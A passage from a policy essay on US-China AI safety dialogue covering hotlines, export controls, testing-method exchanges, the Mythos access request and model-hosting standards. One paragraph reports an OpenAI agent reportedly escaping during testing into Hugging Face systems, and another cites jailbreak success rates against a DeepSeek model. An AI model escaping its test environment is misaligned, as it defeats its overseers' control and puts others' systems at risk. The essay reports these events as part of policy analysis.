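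Crisis lines have failed too. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on one, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears the same could happen with an AI hotline. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the new incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

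An agreement can also be impossible to enforce. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" giving their companies a competitive advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last. A promise not to develop AI with hostile intent would be unenforceable for the same reason.

Kimmel also asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for AI talks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China, and six worked on unofficial talks about AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

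The sample is tiny, and Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts. Still, the disagreement suggests that people who know AI well may underestimate how easily official talks go wrong for reasons unrelated to AI.

Kimmel advises beginning with chemical, biological and nuclear threats and with misuse by terrorists and criminals, where the two governments' interests mostly align. A working group could first share information, which risks little, and then cooperate more closely. Export controls would stay in the economic talks. Kimmel also wants Washington to invite written comments from companies and researchers, as it did for the Board of Trade. He wants both presidents to endorse the talks publicly so that officials have political cover.

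Stimson also wanted the leaders' authority behind the approach, but he expected it to produce a major agreement quickly. Kimmel thinks treaties are unlikely in the near term and treats information sharing as the foundation for anything more ambitious.

### Can chips be kept out?

Chinese scholars who favor cooperation agree that it can continue during a wider rivalry. Just before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that safety was one of the few areas where constructive engagement was still possible. In return, Xiao asked Washington to stop treating every part of AI governance as a matter of containment or ideology.

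By September Xiao was more specific about what the talks needed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that progress would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence," and that it would help if the two governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also criticized Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which left Washington to propose most of the topics.

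Xiao's request concerns only the timing of new export controls, so it is much smaller than asking Washington to lift existing ones. Washington ignored it and tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, but by Bessent's account Xi still agreed there to a principle on military AI. So agreeing on general statements does not seem to require the restraint Xiao asked for, though detailed technical work might.

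Chinese state media have been more hostile. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue. At the end of August, the state television post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions also warned that Washington was trying to make its own "safety boundaries" the world's default rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the account behind the post, Yuyuantantian, often signals official thinking.

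The post made any "substantive" discussion conditional on American companies facing the same rules, but this condition concerned AI itself, not an outside dispute. Officials discussed AI in New York three weeks later, even though American companies could still choose whether to submit their most capable models for government review. Either Beijing did not insist on the condition or it did not consider those talks substantive.

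According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts also fear that American testers could use joint tests to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. Beijing would probably refuse to let anyone inspect a model's code, training data or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). But without such access, each side would find it hard to check the other's promises. Sheehan's approach avoids this problem because it involves no promises to verify.

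Chips are harder to leave out, because many Chinese analysts regard them as part of the same subject. Fudan University's analysis of the May summit's AI agenda began with export controls. The two governments can agree not to discuss chips at a meeting, but the controls will still make Chinese officials suspicious of what Americans propose there.

The suspicion does little harm to an exchange of testing methods, because a Chinese laboratory can try an American test and see whether it works. Limits on training powerful models would be harder to separate from other disputes. The most obvious way to set them is to limit computing power, and negotiators could hardly discuss that without discussing chips. Separation is therefore realistic for the early steps its supporters recommend, but much less so for the kind of binding limits Stimson wanted. MacCarthy and Schonander still see a need for trust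 later, since they would postpone red lines and restrictions on release until the two sides had restored a minimum of it.

The choice of officials also makes the talks harder to separate from other disputes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations run by the US Treasury, which has traditionally had little to do with AI. The government's main experts on testing advanced models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but they have no power over whether a company releases one. China has no agency clearly in charge of evaluating such models either. If specialists ran the talks, they could keep tariffs out of them but would have little authority to commit their governments.

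### Offers without a return

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by Christina Knight and Scott Singer copied on QOSHE, argues for a narrow conversation "divorced from the ups and downs" of the two countries' wider relationship. Few people propose that Washington simply give China something to make its AI safer, but this essay comes fairly close, citing the nuclear safety help that Americans gave the Soviet Union.

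Americans would benefit directly from safer Chinese models. In US government tests, common tricks for getting around safeguards drew harmful responses from a DeepSeek model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models.

Knight and Singer propose that the two countries share how to look for a danger but not what they find. For example, to learn whether AI helps people make a dangerous compound, researchers can watch volunteers attempt the work in a secure laboratory and compare the help they get from AI with the help they get from published literature. The countries could discuss laboratory security and harmless substitutes for the dangerous experiments, but would keep secret how experts get help from the model. They could also compare filters and other safeguards around a finished model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings.

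Even this proposal is more of an exchange than a gift, because Knight and Singer expect China to build up its own technical capacity and contribute. They don't ask for a halt in development, so Washington would give up much less than Stimson proposed and get much less in return.

Access to an American model would be a far bigger first step. In the spring of 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to let China use its Mythos model, at an unofficial meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that the company refused and that the National Security Council was alarmed by the exchange. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

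The request had a reasonable defensive purpose. Anthropic was letting selected organizations use Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and Chinese banks and power companies have software to fix too. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the program grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* reports that Chinese officials thought Mythos might be used as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied them access for normal purposes.

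But unlike a lock on a nuclear weapon, Mythos is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Giving it to China would have required American officials to trust Chinese users to fix the flaws they found and not exploit them, and Anthropic would have had few ways to check. Anthropic also can no longer decide alone whether to share the model. In June the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to its newest models, and by mid-July only approved American users could have the most capable one.

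Handing Mythos to China would have been more like the gift that Stimson's critics in the cabinet imagined than the mutual halt he proposed. But Stimson had expected exclusion to make the Soviets work harder, and the refusal has likewise given China another reason to build a model like Mythos, though it was surely going to try anyway.

Washington could help Chinese defenders without giving them the model. When American AI finds a flaw in open-source software that both countries use, the government could make sure the repair is published promptly. This is one of the two topics on which the former officials in Kimmel's survey expected progress. It might also be a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because a government that planned to attack China would prefer to keep the flaw secret. But Americans need the repair too, so Beijing could reasonably doubt that Washington had sacrificed much.

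Help has already gone from China to the United States. Xiao describes how an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent. The agent had reportedly escaped during testing into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No government had to negotiate for the Z.ai model because anyone could use it, but that openness also lets criminals use Chinese models.

| Proposal | Outside demands | Matching steps | Binding limits | Need for trust |
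|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson's September terms | None | Required | A halt in bomb production | Essential |
| AI safety in parallel | None | Not required | A bonus, if they come | None at first |
| Exchange without negotiation | None | Not required | Perhaps later | Low at first, more for later limits |
| Xiao's proposals | No new restrictions just before talks | Some joint measures | Mostly voluntary | A minimum |
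| Sharing how to test | None | Both sides contribute | None | Low |
| Access to Mythos for defense | None | None | None | Very high |

The proposals that need little trust also restrain neither country very much.

### The objection that talks produce only talk

Both governments may have reasons to hold talks without acting on them. Kimmel mentions wanting to add an item to a summit announcement, look responsible or delay binding rules. Asia Society warns that when leaders endorse a dialogue without capable agencies to support it, they get "a channel rather than a process." The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US president.

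Supporters reply that talks have some value even without an agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials expect the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, though that prospect also gives Beijing a good reason to say little. The columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. She would not let negotiators trade tariff truces or access to chips for safety promises.

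Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI that help show whether China needs to be offered something in return for working on AI safety. Monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results alongside a release over the past year. The research grew without a bargain, which supports Sheehan's view that self-interest will produce some safety work. It is also hard to credit official talks with the growth, because they had lapsed for almost all of this time, though experts from China and the West continued to meet unofficially.

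Gene editing offers some evidence that outside discussion can influence Beijing. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had secretly edited. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of genes that people pass on to their children and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer credit international efforts with encouraging these reforms, and other countries did not have to make concessions on other issues to get them. But China had little to lose by banning a practice that most scientists condemned, and holding back its best AI models would be a much greater sacrifice.

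### The objection that leverage will not last

Separating the talks might also waste American leverage. China is building its own chips, and as they improve, American chips become less valuable to it. If Washington spends several years comparing testing methods, it may have little left to offer when it wants binding limits. Stimson had a similar worry about delay in 1945.

Washington can keep chips out of the safety talks and still bargain with them elsewhere, as it did in the 2025 deal on rare-earth magnets. It therefore loses less leverage than it seems to, and the loss matters only if Beijing would have accepted serious safety limits in return for chips and then carried them out properly, which Sheehan doubts.

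Washington also has leverage over Chinese developers that does not depend on chips or a deal with Beijing. MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and that auditors test every model against them before release. Washington could require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if they passed. Chinese developers would have a reason to comply, because many American companies use their models. By one analyst's count, Chinese open models make up more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models.

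The rule would also bind American developers, which would partly meet the demand in the Yuyuantantian post. It would not cover models that Chinese companies keep private or that the Chinese military builds for itself, and a determined user could still download a banned model from a site abroad.
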